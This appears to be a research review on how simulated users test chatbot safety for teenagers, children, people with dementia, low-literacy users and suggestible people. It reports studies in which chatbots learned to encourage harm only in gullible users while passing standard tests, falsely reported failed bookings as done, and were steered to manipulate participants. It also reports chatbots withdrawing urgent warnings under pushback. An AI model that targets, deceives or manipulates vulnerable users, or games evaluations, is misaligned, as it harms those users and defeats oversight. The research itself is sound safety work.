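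Some advice that sounds safe for children can put them in danger. In 65 replies to cases where a parent or relative might be the source of the harm, about a quarter told the child to turn to a parent or family member without ruling out the person who might be responsible. Only 31% explicitly suggested someone else. A judge who only checks whether a reply mentions a "trusted adult" would pass one that sends a teenager back to a violent stepfather.

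For longer conversations, Arif and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 31B play the child for five exchanges. They first altered the model so that it wouldn't refuse the role, because the scenarios include sensitive subjects. Three adult annotators rated 70 of 100 simulated questions as clearly childlike, 26 as slightly off and four as not childlike. No children checked the questions, and no human experts directly checked the judge's scores.

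### When a teenager pushes back

The largest of these tests comes from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. *Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026) announced the project in August and reported that models often refused a direct request to act as a teenager's therapist or romantic partner, but were less consistent when the same role developed through coaching or grief support.

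The full results followed in November in *SAFE-Teen*. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios with users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of these, the chatbot was told that the user was a teenager and asked to put safety first and discourage dependence.

| Failure | Without these instructions | With them |
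|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

These percentages are higher than the failure rates for single conversations because a chatbot fails a criterion for a whole scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's several versions. The comparison between the columns is more useful. Having the user's age helped chatbots avoid behaviour that the instructions discouraged, but did not help them detect hints. Even when it has information that the user is fifteen, a chatbot may still treat the question about Sunday buses as an ordinary travel question.

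The researchers also varied how the teenager behaved. When a conversation reached a suitable point, such as a refusal by the chatbot, they copied it and gave the teenager a different reply in each copy, so the reply was the only planned difference. Without the added instructions, emotional pressure from the teenager raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing mental health conditions and 9.7 for medication advice.

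Disclosing less had a smaller effect than refusing help or pushing back. This seems to be only weak evidence against the worry that simulated users speak too plainly, because most of these comparisons began after the chatbot had already asked about what the teenager was withholding. If the chatbot never asked, the simulated teenager raised the matter later anyway, but a real teenager might log off without mentioning it.

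Four clinicians helped to choose the simulator for *SAFE-Teen* by rating ten conversations. Of their 12 ratings of teenagers played by GPT-5.6 Terra, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". Adolescents did not validate the messages, which *SAFE-Teen* lists as a limitation. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, the child-safety project KORA had a language model play 10- and 15-year-olds in 11 popular apps. Its judge gave 47% of the 1,144 conversations a failing grade. KORA says it cannot be sure that its simulated children talk to AI as real ones do.

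### Real children's language

Comparisons of model-written and real child language have used everyday speech and stories rather than chats with an AI. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. Language models playing older children used longer sentences and more abstract words, which matched the broad trends in the transcripts. GPT-4o came closer than Llama 3 to the real children on most measures. These measures are averages, so a simulated child could match all of them without ever misunderstanding an answer.

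*Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares picture stories written by models with texts by German children, and notes that ethical and practical constraints have limited the use of collections of children's texts. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) finds no systematic research on using real children's data to give AI agents the abilities of a particular age.

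*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) collected 344 real chat logs from 11 people aged 13 to 25. A persona writer can learn from these logs how some young people type, but 11 people are far too few to estimate how common any behaviour is. Teenagers who hide their chats from their parents may well be the ones a safety test most needs, but they were unlikely to take part because the researchers enrolled parents before inviting their teenage children.

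### What adults posing as teenagers can find out

Testers can also open an account with a false age and type the messages themselves. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, did this to assess ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI announced this set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it. Testers registered most of the accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and a few with an age of 19. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

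In one experiment, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and played four teenagers in crisis, for between five minutes and an hour. They spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parent accounts received no alerts. In the rest of the testing, which lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. The two sent before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the tester first disclosed a crisis, and the two sent after it arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

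OpenAI disputes this. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), a spokesperson said that linking the accounts takes several hours and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Common Sense Media replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The four alerts that did arrive fit both explanations, because they came from accounts that were older and also full of messages about crises. The accounts that had been linked long enough favour Common Sense Media's explanation, but it has not said exactly how many there were. Repeating the experiment on accounts linked a day before testing would largely settle the matter.

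Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that offered any resource, including a professional, fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies. The share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger data show an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both results may be accurate, since the testers used a fixed list of prompts and OpenAI's figure comes from real traffic.

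Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play and generally did not help users harm themselves. For example, it refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. Clinical reviewers considered much of its crisis advice sound.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the assessment's two rounds, so the new protections may not have caused the differences. Common Sense Media did not calculate how well its raters agreed. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from companies that include makers of products the organization evaluates, so the organization does not depend financially on a dispute with the industry.

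Adults posing as teenagers can test parts of a product that *SAFE-Teen*'s API conversations never reach, such as parental alerts, account settings and time limits. They can also say dangerous things without putting a child at risk. If the protections fail when an adult states a crisis outright, the result doesn't depend on how convincingly the adult portrays a teenager.

How testers portray a child matters more for age prediction, because OpenAI estimates a user's age from several signals, including when and how the person uses ChatGPT. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing middle school and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but did not switch on the teen protections. OpenAI responded that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test shows that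 stating an age isn't enough to switch on the teen protections. It doesn't measure how often OpenAI fails to recognise real 13-year-olds, because an adult working through a list of prompts may not use an account the way a child does.

Adult testers also can't show what a child would understand. After the launch, ChatGPT's replies to the same mental health prompts were about half as long but harder to read. Their reading level rose from eighth to tenth grade on a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The testers understood the replies, but a 13-year-old might not realize that a paragraph about electrolytes and heart rhythm means they need to go to hospital now.

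Teenagers can do some of the testing. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes a workshop in which 17 teenagers audited AI systems for harmful biases and other problems and produced useful findings. Teenagers could also read simulated messages and point out anything that no one their age would write. *SAFE-Teen* lacks this check, which would not expose them to a crisis conversation.

### People who forget or misread the answer

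A person with dementia may ask the same question repeatedly, lose track of a long reply or forget what the chatbot told them ten minutes ago. Someone with an intellectual disability may remember the reply but take a polite suggestion as an order. The danger for these users often lies in what they remember of a reply or how they interpret it.

In an invented example, a man with mild dementia takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. His knee hurts, so he asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. The chatbot clearly tells him not to take it, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and to ask his pharmacist for an alternative. After they chat about his garden for a while, he asks what people take for a sore knee. The chatbot answers that many people take ibuprofen, "though as I mentioned, it may not be right for you".

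He no longer remembers the warning, so the second answer sounds to him like a recommendation with some polite hedging, and he takes two tablets. A judge who reads the transcript sees a clear warning followed by a reminder, and may well pass the chatbot.

An ordinary simulated user would not forget a warning given earlier in the conversation, because the language model playing the user processes the whole conversation before writing each message. Telling the model "you are forgetful" may make it act confused, but the warning is still in its input. VERA-MH also gives its simulated users a memory meant to reduce repetition, although people with dementia may repeat themselves.

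To simulate forgetting, testers could hide older messages from the simulated user while the target model keeps the full conversation. After each reply, they could ask the simulated user what it intends to do next. The judge would check whether each reply is safe for someone who remembers nothing before it. This method might not reproduce misreading, because language models have difficulty simulating people who understand less than the models do. Testers would still need to learn from real people which phrases those people misread.

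Most existing simulators of cognitive impairment were built for purposes other than safety testing. *DemMA* (2026) simulates several types and stages of dementia, with breakdowns in conversation that change from turn to turn. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) is meant to help train carers. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulates cognitively impaired patients by steering the language model itself as it writes, rather than relying on written instructions alone. A safety tester could adapt these systems, but how a patient answers a nurse may be a poor guide to what they would type to a chatbot. *DemMA* presents avoiding sensitive real-world data as an advantage, but a safety tester would need that data to measure the fidelity error.

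A search for dementia simulators found these three systems but no chatbot safety test built on them. The search did not cover aphasia (difficulty producing or understanding language), brain injury or intellectual disability, or studies of how people with any of these conditions use chatbots. Safety tests that simulate people with these conditions may therefore exist. A dementia simulator would represent them poorly, since someone with aphasia may remember the warning about ibuprofen but be unable to find the words for a follow-up question.

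### SIM-UT and users far from the average

Tests of three WhatsApp health services have come closer to real users. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) simulated users of a diabetes coach in Kenya, a hearing-health service in South Africa and a respiratory screening service in India. Staff who ran the services read samples of earlier conversations and used them to correct the personas, repeating this until they considered the simulated conversations representative.

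The resulting users differ from the default in how they write, what they know and what they can afford. One Kenyan woman mixes Swahili and English, and complains that the coach recommends brown rice and oats when she can only afford cheap flour. Some Indian users write Hindi in Latin letters, misspell the names of their medicines or know a pill only by its colour and shape. One Hindi phrase literally means nausea, but people also use it to mean feeling generally unwell.

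Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users in conversations of up to ten turns, with more than 5,000 turns in total. The most serious failure occurred when users played down an emergency. One simulated user, 18 weeks pregnant, reported bleeding, and the chatbot correctly told her to seek urgent care. She replied that it had happened after sex and had stopped, and the chatbot agreed that this was usually not a problem. In the first round in Kenya, the chatbots maintained their warning in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software, the chatbots did so in all nine.

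Teenagers' pushback in *SAFE-Teen* had a similar effect. ChatGPT also partly backed down when one of Common Sense Media's testers described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking. When the tester told it to forget everything, it replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Default simulated users would rarely reveal this failure because they are cooperative and accept the first warning.

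Language also caused failures. In the Indian service, the medical model MedGemma directed every English-speaking user correctly, but in Hindi or mixed Hindi and English it consistently missed short qualifiers such as "only for a week", which could decide whether someone was fit to join an exercise programme. After revisions, accuracy across the Indian tests rose from 86% to 92%, and the number of people wrongly accepted fell from four to none.

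Other failures came from the software around the model. In Kenya, a user's "thanks" could end the session while a medical danger was still unresolved. In one case, a user disclosed hearing voices, and the message went to the main menu instead of the chatbot or a human. The simulated users wrote to the working WhatsApp numbers, so testers found faults that tests of the language model alone would have missed.

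The improvements are less certain than the failures. Mittal and colleagues added scenarios between rounds, so the scores don't all come from the same test. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot carried over memories from one simulated user to the next, and once addressed a farmer as a new mother. The developers used failures found by the simulator to fix the chatbots, then measured success with the same simulator, which may not cover all the ways real users play down symptoms. In the South African service, the revised chatbot no longer agreed that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it still recommended only a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

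SIM-UT covers limited literacy only indirectly. Its judge checked whether the South African chatbot used plain language, and the share of scenarios that passed on communication quality rose from 42% to 97% with ChatGPT and from 26% to 95% with MedGemma. But nobody tested whether people who read with difficulty understood the messages. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that real users vary more in language and literacy than their personas do. Someone who can barely read may send a voice message or ask a relative to type, and the relative may leave out an important symptom.

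Translated tests capture even less of this. Arif and colleagues translated their 500 questions without clues into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Answers in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi, and some smaller models did especially badly. But the translated questions keep the structure of the English originals, while a child in Lahore might mix languages, spell words as they sound or ask something different.

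### Coverage compared

| Group | Chatbot safety tests | Who checked the simulated users | Closest real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Several, including *SAFE-Teen* | Clinicians, but no teenagers | 344 chat logs from 11 people aged 13 to 25 |
| Younger children | Arif and colleagues; KORA from age 10 | Adult annotators in Arif and colleagues' test | Transcripts of speech and picture stories |
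| People with dementia | None found; existing simulators mainly serve training | No comparison with real chatbot use found | None found |
| Speakers of less-represented languages | SIM-UT, for three health services | Staff who had read real conversations | Conversations held by the three services |
| People with limited literacy | Only indirectly, through SIM-UT | Nobody checked for literacy | The same conversations, not sorted by literacy |

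Teenagers appear in the most tests, but the three WhatsApp services are best placed to measure a fidelity error. They already have real conversations, a simulator and clinicians who know which symptoms are urgent. They could find real users who played down an emergency, count how often the original chatbot withdrew its warning, and compare that rate with the simulated one. For dementia, researchers would first have to find patients who use chatbots and can consent to sharing their conversations, perhaps with a carer's help. That would favour people in the early stages and those with a carer, so people who are more impaired or live alone could still be missing from the real data.

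## Manipulation and overreliance among highly suggestible users

The harm from manipulation and overreliance is a lasting change in the user, whereas the danger in the warfarin example was what a man with dementia remembered of a reply. Users may hold a belief they would otherwise have rejected, ask the chatbot before every decision, or feel distressed when they can't reach it. A judge can find a dangerous reply in a transcript but can tell much less from it about whether the user changed.

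A simulated user has nothing that could change in this way. Suppose it rates a risky investment at 40 out of 100 before a conversation and 75 afterwards. The underlying language model has not changed, and the 75 is its prediction of what someone like the persona would write. The simulated user has no savings to lose, and it starts the next run at 40 again. A real person who moves from 40 to 75 may buy the investment or forget the conversation within a week, and researchers can follow up to find out which.

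A persona's instructions can also determine the result in advance. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told some simulated participants to tend to accept a chatbot's advice and others to challenge it. How often these simulated users give way therefore reflects their instructions more than how real people behave.

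Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, for example by making them feel guilty. Outcome harm is a resulting change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. Simulated users can provoke manipulation attempts, which a judge can then count, but they are much less certain to predict outcomes, especially for people who are unusually easy to influence.

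### How an average hides suggestible people

Suggestibility is the tendency to accept and act on what others assert or imply. A well-known test of it, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, comes from research on police interviews. The person hears a short story and then answers 20 questions about it, 15 of which are misleading. The interviewer says that the person has made mistakes and asks all the questions again. One score is the number of misleading questions the person went along with, and another is the number of answers that changed under pressure. Other tests measure how people respond to suggestions under hypnosis, or ask them how easily others influence them.

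None of these situations is much like months of friendly conversation with a chatbot, so a high score may not identify the people a chatbot influences most. But a trial without some measure of this kind can easily miss them.

Imagine a trial in which 500 people talk to a chatbot that promotes an investment and 500 others do not. Opinions run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The chatbot moves 98% of people by 1 point and the other 2% by 40 points. The average shift is

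0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.78 points

Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.3 points between groups of this size, so the researchers would probably report no significant effect. Yet ten people in the chatbot group moved by 40 points each, accounting for 45% of all the movement.

If the researchers had known in advance who was suggestible, they could have compared the ten suggestible people in one group with the ten in the other. Chance differences between sets of ten people are about 9 points, so a 40-point gap would be easy to detect. Even a rough questionnaire would help. If all the suggestible people scored in its top tenth, the average shift in that tenth would be 8.8 points, compared with chance differences of about 4. Researchers would have to give the questionnaire before the conversation, because anyone who has just changed their mind looks suggestible.

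### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot can find suggestible users whom researchers miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings simulated by a language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

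In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most users' descriptions implied independence, and these users rewarded sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", had descriptions that implied gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while still advising the other 98% properly. There was little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users shrank. It also persisted when the descriptions no longer indicated that these users were gullible, so any other difference the chatbot could detect between the two groups was enough to produce it.

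Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbots standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with users. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the training users were gameable, the differences disappeared. This is probably because nothing in the test questions marked the user as gameable, so the chatbot behaved as it did with the majority.

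Drawing test users at random from the whole population would not have helped much. If the chatbot encouraged harm in 90% of conversations with the 2% of users who were gameable, and in none of the others, the overall rate would be 1.8%. A tester who drew 100 users would have a 13% chance of including no gameable ones. This coverage error is unusual because training itself raised the harm rate, and only in the missing group, so a developer who tested the chatbot on typical users before and after training would see no change.

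The attempted fixes worked poorly. Filling up to 75% of the training data with examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in a booking task, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped falsely reporting that a failed booking had gone through and started talking users out of their trips. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

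These results show that a chatbot can learn to target a small group, but not how many real people would reward it for doing so. The researchers decided what each kind of user would reward, and they didn't run experiments with real users, which they considered costly and ethically difficult. The chatbots were also small by today's standards, with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

Simulated users are well suited to catching this behaviour. A tester can send the same request twice, once from someone who makes their own decisions and once from someone who does whatever the chatbot suggests, and compare the replies. The simulated user does not have to be persuaded of anything, because the test concerns the chatbot's conduct. It is hard to guess the right cue, however, since a chatbot may have learned to recognise suggestible people by a sign that no tester has thought of.

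### What real users reward

Later work makes the simulated ratings seem more plausible. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than of average ones. A developer who trained on such feedback without correcting for this could reward the behavior they want to prevent.

One reason may be that people don't notice when a chatbot reinforces a one-sided view. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They distinguished comforting the writer from endorsing the writer's account of who was to blame and why. For example, a reply can tell an angry man that his hurt is understandable without agreeing that his brother meant to humiliate him.

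The model replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Its replies were more comforting in both roles. As a friend, it also endorsed the writer's account more often and offered fewer alternative views, while as a therapist it did the opposite. Yet ordinary raters considered the versions about equally helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified.

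The raters judged replies to strangers. People might notice even less when the chatbot endorses their own grievance, or they might know facts that justify the endorsement. Chi and colleagues did not study longer conversations or measure whether any writer's beliefs changed. Their result is a reason for caution about using ratings as evidence of safety, including ratings from simulated users that imitate ordinary raters well.

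### Persuasion in 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in real people in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Depending on the experiment, participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to a chatbot for at least five exchanges and gave their opinion again.

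The chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards one option. One version of its instructions told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other gave it the same goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those who initially opposed the view they heard.

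| Topic | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Some participants also acted on their new views. In the finance experiments, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot staked part of a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

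More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the chatbot was instructed to use one, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the difference in how many people switched sides was small enough to be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, perhaps because they put people off, or because the chatbot resorted to them with people who were already resisting. A tester who counts manipulative replies in simulated conversations therefore can't convert that count into the number of real people who would be persuaded.

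The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide little evidence about suggestible people. They report results by topic and country, but not by participants' susceptibility. Participants answered questionnaires on trust in AI and knowledge of finance after the conversation, which could have affected their answers. They were recruited from crowd-work platforms, so the sample excluded people who could not manage paid online tasks. Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation that exploits vulnerable populations to future research.

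The measures would also hide a small group that moved a lot, because someone who went from 49 to 51 counted as having switched sides, just like someone who went from 10 to 90. But susceptibility does seem to vary with who takes part. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes changing more and sometimes less.

Earlier research does not settle how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it knows about the person it is trying to persuade. According to Akbulut and colleagues' review, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects of personalisation in 2025. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the studies define personalisation differently. A small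 average effect is also compatible with a large effect on a few people.

### Manipulation of simulated and real participants

Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants. With the manipulative instructions, 64.5% of the chatbot's replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative technique, compared with 30.3% of its replies to people. When the chatbot was given only the goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulations correctly showed which instructions produced more manipulation, but their rates of manipulative replies were more than twice those in conversations with people.

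Critics of default simulated users would expect the opposite if all the simulated users' errors made AI look safer. Akbulut and colleagues think that real and simulated participants probably behave differently in conversation. The instructions may also have differed. The researchers note that they could prompt the chatbot more adversarially with no real person at risk. The judge adds uncertainty too, because it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples of manipulation but 57% on a harder set with many borderline cases.

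The comparison covers only what the chatbot wrote. Comparing persuasion would require giving real and simulated participants the same starting opinions and the same chatbot, then checking whether the same share of each group switched sides. Even if the shares matched, the test would need to break down the results by susceptibility, because a simulator in which everyone moved by 1.78 points would match the average in the imaginary investment trial but miss the people who moved by 40.

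### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Dependence takes longer to develop than a change of opinion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, that asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Each week, participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

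Longer daily use was associated with worse results on all four measures. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. That average could mean that everyone was slightly more dependent, or that a tenth of people were a whole point more dependent. It is also unclear whether longer use caused the worse results, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming dependent would naturally talk longer.

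Fang and colleagues looked for people at higher risk in an analysis they call exploratory. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the trial, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. Those who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent, as did those who trusted ChatGPT more. But participants answered the trust questionnaire at the end of the trial, so their trust may be a result of dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so people prone to attachment might have become lonelier over those weeks anyway.

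Comparisons between the randomly assigned versions are stronger evidence. Among people who were already highly dependent, those who used the expressive voice finished less dependent than those who used text. A persona writer would probably have expected a warm voice to deepen an existing attachment. But the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the high scores partly reflect how people had already reacted to their version. None of these measures tests suggestibility.

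The trial probably lost many of the people most relevant to this section. Of the 2,539 adults who enrolled, only 981 (39%) were in the final sample. The researchers required fluent English and excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row, took more than 72 hours to return a main survey or sent too few messages. Someone in crisis could fail these requirements. Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. They exchanged a little over 300 messages each with the chatbot, while one person in the chat logs of harmed users exchanged more than 121,000.

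In the trial, the average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. A simulator could therefore reproduce the trial's averages by making none of its simulated users very dependent. A useful test would check whether it could identify the few people whose scores rose.

### Vulnerability in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem of recruitment by analysing conversations that people had with Claude for their own reasons. Disempowerment potential rose with users' vulnerability, but the vulnerability scale measures acute crisis and badly compromised judgement that show in a conversation, rather than suggestibility. A calm, articulate man who believes whatever he reads might be graded as not vulnerable. A grader may also treat a user's acceptance of a strange claim as a sign of vulnerability, which would create part of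 the correlation between vulnerability and disempowerment potential. Grading vulnerability from a user's earlier conversations and harm from later ones would remove this circularity.

Signs of actual harm also appear only if the person mentions them to the chatbot. Someone who quits a job on Claude's advice and never writes about it again looks the same as someone who ignored the advice. The study can therefore show where manipulation and dependence are likely to occur, but follow-up interviews would be needed to learn how often they do.

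### A simulated user with psychological states

*SimAI* aims to give simulated users an inner structure that a conversation can affect. Most simulators generate messages directly from a persona, but SimAI puts a network between the two. The network's nodes are events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, and an arrow between two nodes means that one causes, triggers or reinforces the other. Arrows can run both ways, so the network can represent vulnerability-amplifying loops like those in SIM-VAIL.

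One of the cases behind the system is Victoria, a 23-year-old with post-traumatic stress disorder after a car accident. Her network includes the accident, the thought that she was in danger, fear, avoidance, difficulty travelling and missed work. In an invented example, a chatbot suggests that she drive to work tomorrow, and the simulated Victoria answers like this:

1. The model playing Victoria reads the conversation and her whole network, in which some arrows carry a mark for links she isn't yet aware of.
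2. The suggestion reminds her of the accident, which activates the thought that she is in danger.
3. Arrows lead from that thought to fear and from fear to avoidance, so these states become more likely.
4. The model records the newly active state, fear, in a separate field. It then writes her message, which might say that she got as far as the car door yesterday and went back inside.
5. The chatbot's reply determines what happens next. If it tells her to stay at home this week, avoidance may lead to missed work. If it asks what went through her mind at the car door, a link she was unaware of may surface.

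The network stays the same throughout. Each reply activates a different part of it, but no arrow becomes stronger, and the instructions forbid states that are not already there. This seriously limits the study of manipulation, because a manipulator often succeeds by adding a belief. Under these rules, a chatbot could worsen Victoria's avoidance but could not convince her that her sister had caused the accident. She also could not come to need the chatbot's approval before each journey unless that need was in her network from the start.

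To train the model, the researchers had another language model read each finished conversation and reconstruct the network from it. They scored the result with

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of reconstructed arrows that belong to the target network and R is the share of the target's arrows that the reconstruction recovered. If the target had eight arrows and the reconstruction six, four of them correct, P would be 0.67, R would be 0.5 and F would be 0.57. Training made the model favour conversations with high scores over those with low ones. This rewards a simulated patient for being true to its network, which language models derived from published psychotherapy cases, but says nothing about whether real patients work that way.

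The 30 mental health professionals and trainees who interviewed the simulated patients gave SimAI an average of 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of four simulators. SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the best competitor's 4.47. A separate comparison suggests that the network helps. GPT-5 rated the realism of behaviour at 3.6 for a plain profile, between 3.9 and 4.0 with a network, and 4.4 after training.

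The researchers also tested three chatbots in long conversations with 42 simulated users, using the Lee study's scoring system. GPT-4o was the riskiest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5, the same order as in the Lee study after the full history. That agreement is encouraging, but the two tests may share material, since in one published failure the simulated user calls the chatbot Anima, the name it had taken in Lee's conversation.

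The researchers say that their safety estimates depend on how well the simulator represents real patients. They say future work should check the findings against expert role-play, long-term records of real people and, where ethical, natural conversations. Whether the findings hold for real users is therefore untested. For suggestible users, the comparison would need to cover what people believe and do after the conversation ends, which neither the network nor the clinicians' ratings measure.

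### Predictions made before a long trial

A long trial with real users could show whether simulation predicts these changes, provided that the researchers commit to its predictions first:

1. Before anyone uses the chatbot, the researchers measure volunteers' suggestibility, attachment, loneliness and past chatbot use.
2. They randomly assign participants to one of two versions of a chatbot, both of which the developer considers fit for release, or to a group that gets neither.
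3. They build simulated users from the questionnaires and run them with both versions. They then publicly register a prediction for each level of suggestibility, stating which version will cause more dependence or false belief and by how much.
4. They follow the real participants for a year, including those who stop using the chatbot, and measure beliefs, spending, social contact and dependence. They measure them again some months after access ends.

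Scores for emotional dependence in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.73 points. With the same spread, detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two chatbot versions among the most suggestible tenth of people would take about 210 of them per version. If only 39% finished, as in that trial, researchers would have to enrol almost 1,100 people from this tenth. Finding them would mean screening about 11,000 volunteers, slightly more than took part in the DeepMind experiments. Adding an equal number of less suggestible participants would bring enrolment to about 2,200, not counting the group without a chatbot. Detecting a 0.2-point difference in the effect between suggestible and other people would take about twice as many participants.

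The trial would expose suggestible people to products that most of them can already use, but the researchers would still need a rule for when to withdraw a participant's access. They should also include participants who drop out in their analysis where possible, since excluding them could remove the people who were harmed most.

Predicting who will be dependent at the end is too easy a test of simulated users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a participant whose dependence score was one point higher after the first week scored about 0.76 points higher at the end, so a forecast that nobody changes much would look accurate. Predicting the difference between the two versions is harder, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. If simulated users predicted that difference correctly for most people but not for the most suggestible tenth, developers could still use them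 to compare versions for ordinary users, but would need real participants to learn how a new version affects the people it influences most.
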